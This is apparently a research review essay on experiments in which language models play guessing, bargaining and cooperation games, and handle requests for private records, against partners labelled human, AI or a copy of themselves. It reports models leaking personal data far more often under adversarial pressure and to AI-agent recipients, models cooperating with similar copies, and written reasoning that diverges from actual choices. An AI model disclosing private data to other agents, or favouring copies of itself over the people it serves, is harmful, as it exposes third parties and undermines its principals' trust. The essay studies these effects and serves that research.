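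However, Zhang and Sarkar stated or strongly implied how far the opponent would reason, whereas a model told only that it is playing "other AI models" has to form that expectation itself. The same four models were much less reliable when they had to infer the opponent's depth of reasoning from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves contained little noise, the models were right in at most 18% of trials in an auction and at most 2.5% in a bargaining game, compared with 81% to 91% in the game just described. A label therefore plausibly works through an existing assumption about AIs rather than a careful estimate of how they play.

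No one seems to have repeated the three-label experiment on models released in 2026. In the closest newer study, *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 20 models played the guessing game only against recorded guesses by real people. The most successful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of their sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol won 10% and GPT-5.4 won 8%, so newer models are not necessarily better at predicting how people will guess. They also may not have kept the expectations about humans that their predecessors seemed to have in 2025.

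### People playing against language models

People also guess lower against language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player version for a prize of £3. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the chatbots, and the share of students who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

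The students did not become different people when their opponents changed, so the experiment shows that one player with different expectations can produce a gap in the same direction as the models'. The students' gap was 6 points, much smaller than the models' typical 20. Barak and Costa-Gomes also cite an earlier experiment in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates.

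The order of the games weakens the evidence for the students' gap. The games against humans always came first, so some students may have guessed lower against the chatbots simply because they had had longer to think about the game. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against students was the first task. Without that session, the gap in averages shrinks to 4.1 points and could be due to chance. The share of zeros still rises from 5.6% to 16.7%, but the increase falls just short of statistical significance.

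Eleven students guessed 0 against the chatbots, and Barak and Costa-Gomes asked them why. Six thought the chatbots would be able to reason their way to 0. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing the same number, so that everyone would share the prize. A guess of 0 therefore doesn't always mean that the player considers its opponents highly rational. A model might also guess 0 against "AI models like you" because similar players can agree on that number.

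The students were playing against GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, two early models. Both chose 50, so any lower guess would have beaten them. The students' expectations were wrong, but acting on them did not hurt their results.

### The case for self-awareness

Kim defines self-awareness as the capacity to reason differently about different types of opponent, and says this is a claim about behaviour, not consciousness. The definition still has little to do with the self. A student who guesses lower against ChatGPT than against other students would count as self-aware, although the student has only expressed an opinion about ChatGPT. GPT-4.1 nano fails the test because it guesses 0 against everyone, which shows that it ignores its opponents but not how well it understands itself.

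The finding that this capacity emerges in more advanced models has a similar problem, because larger models also respond more to differences between humans. Alekseenko and colleagues tested several sizes of Llama, Meta's family of open models. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, guessed 29.4 on average against first-year students and 11.6 against a game theory audience. The 8-billion-parameter version raised its average guess from 43.4 to 55.9, when it should have lowered it. It seems more natural to say that larger models are better at using information about their opponents.

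Kim's statistical test of the 21 self-aware models is also circular. Kim selected these models because they guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans, and then tested whether they showed the same gap as a group. The p-value was below one in a billion and all 21 models showed the gap, but the selection guaranteed that all 21 would.

Redoing the comparison with all 28 models in the published results gives typical median guesses of 20 against humans, 2 against other AIs and 1 against "AI models like you". Twenty-four models have a lower median against other AIs than against humans, and the other four have the same median for both. So the gap between guesses against humans and against AIs is real, but selecting models made it look more uniform than it was.

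The selection matters more for the claim that models rank themselves above other AIs. Kim counted a model as self-aware only if its median guess against "AI models like you" was no higher than its median guess against "other AI models". Gemini 2.0 Flash failed this condition by half a point, although its guess was 6 points lower against other AIs than against humans. That drop was larger than the 5 points for GPT-4 Turbo, which Kim counted as self-aware.

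Among the 21 selected models, the median guess falls by an average of 1.15 points from "other AI models" to "AI models like you". Among all 28, it falls by 0.45 points, which could easily be due to chance. The smaller average is not decisive, because almost all of the difference between the two averages comes from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose guess rose by 12 points. Comparing means instead of medians, 23 of the 28 models guessed lower against "AI models like you". The words "like you" probably do have an effect, but it is tiny compared with the effect of changing humans to AIs. It is also hard to measure in models that already guess 0 against AIs, as Kim acknowledges, and 13 of the 28 have a median of 0 under both AI labels.

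A small effect could have an ordinary cause. Suppose a player expects four out of five AI models to guess 0 and the fifth, a weaker model, to guess 30. The average would be 6, so the player should guess 4. If the prompt instead describes the opponents as "like you", a capable model can rule out weak opponents and guess 0. A model that reasons this way ranks itself above some other AI models, which was correct for GPT-5 in 2025.

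Kim warns that models which consider humans less rational may discount human input when they work with people. That may be worth testing directly, but a guess of 20 reflects a fairly accurate prediction of how people play one unusual game. It doesn't imply a low opinion of human judgement elsewhere.

### What the labels imply about the player

Kim begins the prompts by asking the model to imagine taking part in a game, and never states what the model is. Changing the opponents' label therefore also changes what the prompt implies about the model. Both AI labels suggest that the model is playing as an AI, "AI models like you" more strongly, while "humans" leaves this open.

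A character switch is therefore possible. When people play this game, their most common guesses are near 33 and 22. A model that continues the "humans" prompt as a human contestant might well write 22, and seven of the 28 models have a median guess of exactly 22 under that label. When the prompt implies that the player is an AI, the model might write as the kind of perfectly logical machine found in fiction, which would say 0. But a single character who expects humans to guess about 33 and AIs to guess 0 would make the same guesses, so the guesses alone can't show whether the character changed.

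A better experiment would vary the player's identity and the opponents' identity separately. Its four prompts would combine "You are an AI model" or "You are a human contestant" with either human or AI opponents. If only expectations about the opponents matter, the guess should depend only on the opponents. If the identity a prompt implies for the player matters, an AI player should guess lower than a human player against the same human opponents. The experiment would not fully settle the question, because telling a model that it is a human contestant assigns it a character, but it would show how much of the gap depends on the player's stated identity.

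The wording of the labels is also uncertain. Kim's methods section gives them as "other AI models" and "AI models like you", but the results section quotes them as "advanced AI models" and "advanced AI models like you". If the prompts included "advanced", the models were told that their AI opponents were sophisticated but were told nothing similar about the humans. Barak and Costa-Gomes also described the chatbots to their students as "advanced", so if Kim's prompts did the same, neither experiment can show the effect of the word "AI" alone.

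Small changes of wording can matter a lot in this game. Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote their prompts twice, once with synonyms and once as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. The general pattern survived, but the gap between opponents varied widely. These are the differences between a model's average guess against first-year students and against a game theory audience, in points:

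| Model | Original wording | Synonyms | Television show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 2 | 19 |

For GPT-4o mini, replacing the words with synonyms raised the average guess by 7 to 9 points against these two audiences, more than the difference between the audiences under either wording. Kim used only one wording for each label and lists this as a limitation. Rephrasing the prompt is unlikely to eliminate a 20-point gap, but it could change the gap's exact size, and the 1-point difference for "like you" is even less reliable.

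### Split answers from one model

Kim reports medians partly because many models, given the same prompt, guessed 0 in some runs and a much higher number in others. For example, GPT-4.1's median guess against "other AI models" was 0 but its mean was 5.1, so at least half of its guesses were at or near 0 and some were much higher.

To see how this might arise, suppose that GPT-4.1 only ever guessed 22 or 0. Its three means would then correspond to the following numbers of runs out of 50:

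| Label | Mean guess | Runs at 22 | Runs at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20.8 | 47 | 3 |
| Other AI models | 5.1 | 12 | 38 |
| AI models like you | 0.9 | 2 | 48 |

The actual guesses were probably more varied. But the simplified version looks just like a mixture of two characters whose weights change with the label: an ordinary contestant who guesses 22 and a game theorist who guesses 0.

One character could also produce these numbers if it reasoned to a different depth in different runs. Because software picks each token partly at random, one run might stop after two steps and another might continue to the equilibrium. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the written explanations from their own experiment. By its classification, Llama 4 Maverick stopped after a limited number of steps in 313 of its 800 answers and reasoned all the way to the equilibrium in the other 487. Some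 of this variation must be due to the different opponents and rules in the 16 versions of the game, so it only suggests that depth varies by chance. Zhang and Sarkar provide clearer evidence that a model can reason to the wrong depth even when its calculations are right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always calculated each reply correctly, and its mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps.

If depth varied gradually, though, we'd expect many guesses in between, at 14.8, 9.9 and 6.6. Two separate peaks suggest that the model sometimes goes straight to 0, perhaps because it recognises a famous game and retrieves the textbook answer. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models in the Qwen 2.5 family similarly retrieve a level of reasoning associated with the type of game instead of working it out. In Kim's experiment, the word "AI" may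 make the model more likely to retrieve the textbook answer, which would be a wording effect. However, Teo's evidence for retrieval comes mainly from a repeated public goods game, and the newer models in Zhang and Sarkar's experiment did well in games designed to make a remembered answer useless.

The split is evidence against one simple form of the belief account. A character with a single expectation, for instance that AIs will average 8, would guess about 5 every time, not 0 in most runs and 22 in a few. Something must vary between runs, whether the character, the depth of its reasoning or the opinion of AIs it forms along the way.

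Kim has published the reasoning text for all 4,200 runs, so anyone can compare the runs that ended in 0 with those that ended near 22. A difference in tone would be weak evidence of two characters, because an argument that reaches the equilibrium will sound more mathematical whichever character makes it. A more informative test would repeat the "other AI models" prompt and add an unrelated choice after the guess, such as whether to take a gamble. If the model gambles differently when it guesses 0 than when it guesses near 22, under the same label, then two characters would be a much better explanation than one character that sometimes stops reasoning early.

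## Cooperation and coordination games with labelled partners

A guess in the two-thirds game mostly shows what a player expects of its opponents. Games in which players can share or withhold money can show more about the player's character, because a considerate character and a selfish one should play differently even if they expect the same of their partner.

Early studies of cooperation and coordination games mostly examined how closely models resemble people. In 2024, Xie and colleagues had models play trust games as 53 invented people, who decided how much of $10 to send to a partner. The partner received three times that amount and could return some of it. According to Long and Teplica's summary, the models generally trusted their partners. Akata and colleagues had models play simple games over many rounds. Newer experiments keep the game the same and change what the prompt calls the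 partner.

### Matching or avoiding another player's answer

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models to name a city, a colour, a disease and nine other kinds of thing. In one game, the model won a reward only if another player gave the same answer, and in a second, only if the other player gave a different one. The measure of success was the agreement rate, the probability that two separate runs of the same model give the same answer.

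The prompts in the main experiment called the other player "another LLM". With this label, the models agreed 72% of the time when they were trying to match and 27% of the time when they were trying to differ. They agreed 58% of the time when the prompt only asked for an answer. The corresponding rates for American participants were 31%, 4% and 14%, so the models were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing.

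The researchers then repeated both games with two other partner labels. One was "another person", and the other was "another person, who is using an identical copy of you". The table shows how each label changed the agreement rate, in percentage points:

| Partner label | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| A person using an identical copy | +1.7 | −2.0 |

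All four of these changes are tiny, and chance could explain the first but probably not the other three. Adding "Think thoroughly before you answer" to the prompt without a reward had a far larger effect, lowering agreement from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available.

The copy label should matter most when the players are trying to differ. If careful reasoning leads one player to an obscure city, it will lead an identical player to the same city, so the best either can do is choose at random. The models seemed to notice this. With the copy label they wrote 36% more sentences of reasoning than with "another LLM", and more of their reasoning was about random choice. But agreement fell only from 27% to 25%. They could have done better, since agreement was 12% when the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random.

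These small effects are weaker evidence against a character switch than they may seem, because the two players in both games win or lose together. A selfish player has the same reason to match as a generous one, so the word "person" could have turned a calculating character into a considerate one without changing the best answer.

The agreement rate can also stay the same when the answers change. When trying to match, the models most often named Paris (53%), while the American participants most often named New York (50%, compared with 23% for Paris). A model that predicts its partner will answer like these participants should therefore switch to New York. If every run made that switch, the agreement rate would not change, and the label would appear to have had no effect. A better test of the "another person" label would compare the models' answers with people's.

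### Dividing money with a person or an AI

In the ultimatum game, the players' interests conflict. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing. In experiments, people usually offer 40% to 50% of the sum.

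Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in both roles with sums from $10 to $10,000. They varied whether the partner was a person or an AI, and whether the model was playing for itself or advising a user. As responder, the model stated the smallest share it would accept. This table shows how much each answer changed when the partner was a person instead of an AI, in percentage points of the total, averaged over the four sums:

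| Model | Offer, playing for itself | Offer, advising a user | Minimum accepted, playing for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | +20 | +37 | +6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −8 | −40 | −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | +11 | +3 | +1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +33 | +1 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −22 | +15 | −25 |
| Mistral 7B | +15 | +1 | 0 |

When playing for themselves, four of the six models offered more to people than to AIs, and two offered less. The label had opposite effects even on the two Llama models, which come from the same developer. We would expect more consistent results if human partners generally brought out a kinder character. However, most of these models are small and older, and newer ones may behave differently.

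Even for a single model, the effect can change direction with the amount of money. These are the approximate offers of two models playing for themselves, calculated from Araujo and Uhlig's regression:

| Model and partner | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, another AI | 54% | 38% | 22% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a person | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3, another AI | 50% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
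| Gemma 3, a person | 11% | 17% | 23% | 29% |

Gemma appears much less generous to people than to AIs when the amount is $10, but this reverses at $10,000. An experiment that used only one of these amounts would miss the reversal.

DeepSeek looks more consistent, at least towards people. It offered them half regardless of the sum, and when advising a user it also recommended offering people about half, but AIs only 10%. It may follow a norm of splitting equally with people, or it may predict that people will reject unequal splits. An experimenter could test this by stating in both the human-partner and AI-partner prompts that the partner has to accept any offer. If DeepSeek still offered people more than AIs, the risk of rejection could not be the reason.

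As responder, Llama 3.2 accepted small shares from another AI but demanded at least half from a person. Different expectations about the offer can't explain this, because the responder states a minimum that applies whatever the offer turns out to be. The difference may reflect a belief that fairness matters only between the model and people, or the mention of a person may have brought out a character who refuses unfair offers. The experiment included no unrelated choice that could distinguish between these explanations.

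As in Kim's guessing game, the AI label can carry an implied self-label. When the model plays for itself, its partner is called "another artificial intelligence model", which implies that the model is one too. When it advises a user, the user is the player and the partner is just "an artificial intelligence model". The large gaps for DeepSeek and Gemma in the advice column therefore can't come from an implied self-label. For GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, the gap almost disappears when the model gives advice. The gaps when these models play for themselves might come from the implied self-label, or from a norm about how the model itself should treat people.

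Some models offered their partner far more than half. Araujo and Uhlig call this an "altruistic mode" and suggest that training models to be helpful may have caused it. But the models' written explanations were mostly about the risk of rejection. Mistral, for instance, advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI because this made a payoff more likely. The abstract of Araujo and Uhlig's revised version (2026) attributes the altruistic offers to acceptance risk. These models could therefore be playing a cautious character with a mistaken belief about its partner, rather than a generous one.

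This explanation also has a problem, because Llama 3.3 offered nearly everything to another AI, but as responder it would accept a little over a quarter from one on average. If it predicted that its partner would respond as it did, a much smaller offer would have been enough.

### Telling a model that it is playing itself

Other experiments identify the partner more precisely than as "an AI". Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, for 20 rounds of the public goods game. The prompt described the partner either as another AI or, falsely, as the model itself. It also either told each model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave only the rules.

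They ran this design twice with different prompts. The table shows how many more points per round, out of 10, each model contributed when the prompt named the model itself as the partner. In these games, both players had the same type of instruction:

| Model | Study 1: collective | Study 1: rules only | Study 1: selfish | Study 2: collective | Study 2: rules only | Study 2: selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
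| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In Study 1, telling a model that its partner was itself lowered contributions between players instructed to act collectively and raised them between players instructed to act selfishly. A general preference for its own kind should have raised the model's contributions under every instruction. Long and Teplica speculate that collective players may have been wary of defection by an equally capable partner. They also note that models sometimes wrote that both players had similar reasoning abilities.

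A simpler possible explanation for both changes is that the prompts with the model's name weakened the effect of the instructions. Those prompts put the instruction, such as "Prioritize collective welfare", after the sentence about the partner, while the prompts without a name opened with it.

The selfish condition may have a more serious problem. According to the paper's main text, both versions of the selfish prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff. But in the full prompts in the appendix, the Study 1 version with the model's name lacks this instruction. If the appendix is accurate, the increases of 2 to 3 points come from comparing models that had a selfish instruction with models that didn't, so they are not evidence about the partner label.

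In Study 2, the printed prompts include the selfish instruction in both versions, and the large increases disappear. That fits the missing-instruction explanation, but Study 2 also used prompts reworded by Gemini 2.5 Flash, no longer required the models to explain each choice, and stopped repeating the rules and the partner's identity every round.

The repetition itself may have affected play. In one Study 1 game, Claude Sonnet 4 complained about the "SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and of its partner's name, and described the framing as increasingly competitive. Remarks about reminders appeared in only 41 of thousands of rounds, but the reminders might have affected other runs without being mentioned.

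Repeated play also makes the averages harder to interpret. When GPT-4o had only the rules and faced a selfish Claude Sonnet 4, naming the partner raised GPT-4o's contributions by 2.1 points. But Claude's contributions rose by 3.0 points in the same games, so GPT-4o may have been responding to a more generous partner. In the first round, neither player has seen what the other contributes. Long and Teplica still report first-round gaps of 2 to 3 points in Study 1 for every model except Llama 4, so reactions to the partner don't explain all of the difference.

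In a third study, four copies of the same model actually played together. Collective Claude Sonnet 4 players contributed up to 2.5 points more when the prompt named their partners, whereas naming partners had slightly lowered their contributions in the first two studies. Selfish Llama 4 players contributed less when partners were named, and GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference. The number of players also differed from the earlier studies, and with four players each point contributed returned only 0.4 points to the player who gave it.

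None of these studies included a human partner, so they can't show whether the models treat people and AIs differently. They do show that the effect of naming a model as its own partner can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. Long and Teplica suggest adding a human partner in future work.

### Cooperation with a partner who reasons similarly

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told models directly how similarly their partner thought, rather than implying it by naming the partner's model. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after being told that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to theirs, from 0% to 100%. The researchers explained in the prompts that similarity referred to how the two agents "reason and come to conclusions", and told the models to maximise their own points.

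When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. All six reached full cooperation by a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of runs, but not at all at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less randomly throughout.

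A selfish player can have reason to cooperate here if it treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. Let *s* be the probability that the partner makes the same move as the player, and take the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Suppose first that a partner who doesn't copy the player always defects. Cooperating then earns 3 points with probability *s* and nothing otherwise, or 3*s* on average. Defecting always earns 1 point, because the partner defects whether or not it copies the player. Cooperating therefore earns more on average when *s* is above 1/3.

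If a partner who doesn't copy the player does the opposite instead, cooperating still earns 3*s* on average, but defecting earns 1 point with probability *s* and 5 points with probability 1 − *s*, or 5 − 4*s* on average. Cooperating earns more when 3*s* is greater than 5 − 4*s*, so *s* must be above 5/7, or about 71%. The similarity needed to justify cooperating can therefore more than double, depending only on what the player assumes about a partner who doesn't copy it.

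Kundu and colleagues used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which gives different thresholds:

| Payoffs | Partner otherwise defects | Partner otherwise does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 5/7 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player that maximizes its expected payoff doesn't need to know how likely a partner who doesn't copy it is to cooperate. Suppose the partner copies the player with probability *s* and otherwise chooses independently, cooperating with probability *q*. Defecting against an independent partner earns exactly 1 point more whatever that partner does, so cooperating earns more on average when *s* is above 1/2, for every value of *q*. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (1 + *q*)/(3 + *q*), which rises from 1/3 to 1/2 as *q* goes from 0 to 1.

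Not everyone accepts this reasoning. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would lead it to expect the best outcome, counting its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do. Causal decision theory considers only the effects of the choice. Since one player's move doesn't cause the other's, a causal reasoner defects even against a perfect copy. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory.

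At 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini gave the causal argument that defecting earns more whatever the other player does. It added that both players will defect because they reason the same way. The six models that cooperated could agree that the two moves will match and disagree only about how to choose in that case, so the difference need not come from generosity or a different prediction about the partner.

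### Evidence for a decision rule

Several results suggest that the cooperating models were following a rule like this one and had not become more generous characters. The best evidence comes from a test in which Kundu and colleagues made cooperation more valuable to the partner without increasing what the player gave up. In theory this lowers the threshold from 50% to 20% in one version and to about 10% in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 should not change the threshold, and it had no clear effect on the models' choices. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's switch from defection to cooperation also became sharper and moved close to the predicted 50%.

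A generous character would have no obvious reason to defect at low similarity and cooperate at high similarity, although it might also cooperate more when its partner has more to gain. The written reasoning contained few signs of generosity. Kundu and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model and at every score, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Arguments that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning texts.

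A high similarity score could still bring out a different kind of selfish character, one who accepts evidential reasoning. Such characters presumably appear in the training data, since philosophers have argued about this problem for decades. This character would differ from the default mainly in its theory of choice, so a high score should also change the model's answers to other decision-theory puzzles in the same conversation, even those that don't involve the partner.

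The models' responses to meaningless scores are harder to explain by a sensible rule. In a later experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which test had supposedly produced the similarity score. Similarity on some tests, such as moral dilemmas, might help predict how an agent will act. Two other tests involved only die rolls or coin tosses, so similarity on them should be uninformative. The prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant the test was.

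Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated in roughly 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the random score reached 100%. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to random scores much as they did to the other scores, while GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

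One explanation is that some models apply the right formula to any percentage in the prompt, even a meaningless one. They would still be following a decision rule. But that can't explain why Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. They had no number to put into the formula, so the mention of similarity alone seems to have made them more cooperative, which is a wording effect.

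When the prompt described the partner as, for example, 20% different instead of 80% similar, Gemini behaved much as before, Gemma now cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku always defected. Random scores misled Gemini, but Gemma mostly ignored them. DeepSeek came closest to both ignoring random scores and behaving the same under either phrasing.

DeepSeek was less consistent in a public goods game with three players. Each player could contribute one point, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally, so a contributor lost half a point overall and each of the other two gained half a point. If each partner copies the player with probability *s*, contributing brings in an extra *s* points on average from the two partners, so it raises the player's expected score when *s* is above 1/2. DeepSeek's contribution rate never exceeded 42%, and Gemma contributed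 only when similarity was 100%. The rule that describes their two-player choices well evidently doesn't always extend to three players.

The similarity score can also matter more than the actual partner. Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity between pairs of models from their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. When the scores were based on how often the answers agreed, the models nearly always defected, and their average payoff was 1.02 points. When the models instead judged their own similarity from the partner's answers and explanations, the scores were much higher and the average payoff rose to 1.62. The models and exam were the same, so the different scores accounted for the extra cooperation.

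Telling a model that its partner is a copy of itself conveys both which model the partner is and whether it will reason the same way. According to Kundu and colleagues, Za, Panos and Cuheln told models in a 2026 workshop paper whether their partner would reach the same conclusion, and found that cooperation depended on expected shared reasoning, not on whether the partner was the same model. If this holds more generally, a model may cooperate with a copy of itself because it expects matching choices rather than out of loyalty to its own kind.

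### How far reasoning text can be trusted

Two of these experiments point to opposite problems with settling the question by reading what the models wrote about their partners.

In the matching and avoiding games, the labels changed the models' written reasoning much more than their choices. Ballestero and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify how each model's reasoning described the other player. When the reasoning mentioned the other player, it usually described an LLM under the original label, a human under "another person" and a copy under the copy label. The models had therefore read the labels correctly, but their agreement rates changed by 2 points or less.

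The copy label also changed how models reasoned in the matching game. With the original label, they often reasoned about which answer would come to the other player's mind. With the copy label, they more often looked for an answer that would stand out to anyone trying to coordinate. Agreement rose by only 1.7 points, although the reasoning alone could suggest a major change in how the models played.

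Rewarding models for matching or differing also changed their reasoning more than their answers. Compared with prompts that simply asked for an answer, the share of reasoning texts with the appropriate strategic arguments rose by 68 percentage points in both games. Agreement rose by only 14 points when models were trying to match and fell by 31 when they were trying to differ. Models trying to differ often described the right strategy but still gave the same answer as their copies.

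Long and Teplica found the reverse. In their first study, contributions often changed by 2 points or more when the prompt named the model itself, but the models seldom wrote about playing against themselves. If the label caused those changes, a reader who searched the models' explanations for mentions of the partner would probably have missed the effect.

They also removed the models' names from the explanations and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score how cooperative each one sounded. In 67 of 72 comparisons, explanations that sounded more cooperative did not go with lower contributions. But they had lost the original scores and could only compare averages for each round. Even a strong correlation would not show that the explanation caused the choice, since something else in the prompt could have caused both.

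A model can also choose consistently but explain its choice with poor reasoning. Some models called the ultimatum game zero-sum, although both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Others claimed that a very generous split was a Nash equilibrium. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations aren't reliable evidence that coherent optimisation produced the offer. References to fairness are equally ambiguous, because many models treated fairness mainly as a way to get an offer accepted.

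One model can also give incompatible arguments to the same prompt. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 argued in one run that both players would see that defection was dominant, and defected. In another, it calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. Those figures are correct if a partner who doesn't copy the player does the opposite. At 50% similarity, Kimi K2.6 found in two runs that the options were tied, but cooperated in one and defected in the other.

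A single character who is unsure how to treat a similar partner could produce both Haiku runs. Haiku reasoned causally in one and evidentially in the other, but it tried to maximise its own points in both, and nothing else in the excerpts suggests two different characters.

Reasoning text can still be useful. Ballestero and colleagues point out that Fish and colleagues had established a causal link between models' written reasoning and their actions in a different setting. Researchers can also check an exact calculation in the text against later choices. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, Gemini's explanations included a threshold of 50%, calculated from the payoffs. This threshold implied that a particular change to the payoffs would produce cooperation at much lower scores, and it did when the researchers made that change.

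## Requests and personal data when the other party is an AI agent

Requests for a stranger's medical records, or for help taking control of an organisation, test the caution that developers train into the assistant character more directly than cooperation games do. If telling a model that its partner is human makes it more likely to play a protective assistant, the model should be more guarded about such requests from a human than from an AI.

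Two studies from 2026 make it possible to test this idea, but they found opposite results. In one, models disclosed more private data to AI agents than to humans, while in the other, they refused requests from AI agents more often. In both studies, the label describes whoever is asking, and the person who needs protection is a third party, such as a patient. An assistant that protects the third party would therefore have to disappoint its human partner, whereas a cooperative player in a game helps its partner.

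### Private records for a human or an AI agent

In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave models invented private records and a request for them, such as "Can you pull up what you have on this patient?" The records contained details like diagnoses, account numbers and social security numbers, and every prompt included the same data-protection policy. The 222 scenarios covered healthcare, finance, law and company personnel files. About 30% used indirect or adversarial methods to extract the data.

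One sentence in the system prompt described the recipient as either a human end-user on a secure portal or an automated AI agent in a multi-agent pipeline (a chain of AI programs that pass work to one another). The researchers also varied whether the model had to answer in ordinary text or in JSON, a structured format for exchanging data between programs. They counted a response as a leak if it disclosed any private data without permission.

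They tested four models from 2024, which gave 3,464 responses in total. These are the shares of responses that leaked something:

| Recipient | Text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

In text, the share of responses that protected everything fell from 16.7% with a human recipient to 5.2% with an AI agent. In JSON, the type of recipient made almost no difference on average.

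Even with a human recipient, these models leaked something in five out of six text responses, largely because the scenarios pressured them to. In a test without adversarial requests, the leak rate was 12%. The main results therefore measure how often models leak under pressure, and the effect of the label could be quite different in ordinary use.

Nearly all of the increase came from healthcare, where leaks in text rose from 59.0% to 83.0%, and finance, where they rose from 79.0% to 98.7%. In the legal and personnel scenarios, models already leaked to humans more than 96% of the time, so the rate had little room to rise when the partner was labeled an AI.

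### Different models, different effects of format

The average for JSON gives the impression that structured output cancels the effect of the label. The results for individual models are much less tidy:

| Model | Human, text | Agent, text | Gap in text (points) | Human, JSON | Agent, JSON | Gap in JSON (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 95.5% | +12.6 | 91.4% | 90.5% | −0.9 |
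| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.2% | 96.4% | +7.2 | 80.2% | 90.5% | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.0% | 91.0% | +23.0 | 69.4% | 59.9% | −9.5 |
| Mistral Large | 94.0% | 96.5% | +2.5 | 90.0% | 92.5% | +2.5 |

In JSON, Claude leaked personal data to agents 10 points more often than to humans, while Llama leaked it to agents about 10 points less often. The average difference is near zero mostly because these two effects cancel out. Claude's gap between humans and agents was larger in JSON than in text.

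Asking GPT-4o for JSON raised its leak rate with human recipients from 82.9% to 91.4%, and also changing the recipient to an agent did not raise it further. GPT-4o may have become less careful whenever an agent recipient or a request for JSON made the prompt look like a data-processing job. This explanation doesn't fit the other models. JSON made Claude more careful with both kinds of recipient, and it made Llama far more careful with agents but hardly changed how it treated humans.

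El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that a structured format makes models resume some filtering of private fields. But they also report that models sometimes treated the field names in JSON as instructions to fill in every field, which would increase leaks. Both effects could occur, in different models or scenarios, and the leak rates alone aren't enough to tell which one did.

### A human engineer as the recipient

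The two recipients differ in more than being human or AI. The pipeline agent works in a technical setting and appears to belong to the organisation's own systems, while the end-user on a portal could be almost anyone. To see how much these other differences mattered, the researchers added a third recipient, a human software engineer who had an identification code like the agent's and was working on a data-processing workflow.

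They ran this comparison on GPT-4o with 100 scenarios and deliberately vague requests, and counted how many private fields each response disclosed:

| Recipient | Average fields disclosed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary human | 4.2 |
| Human software engineer | 4.8 |
| AI agent | 5.0 |

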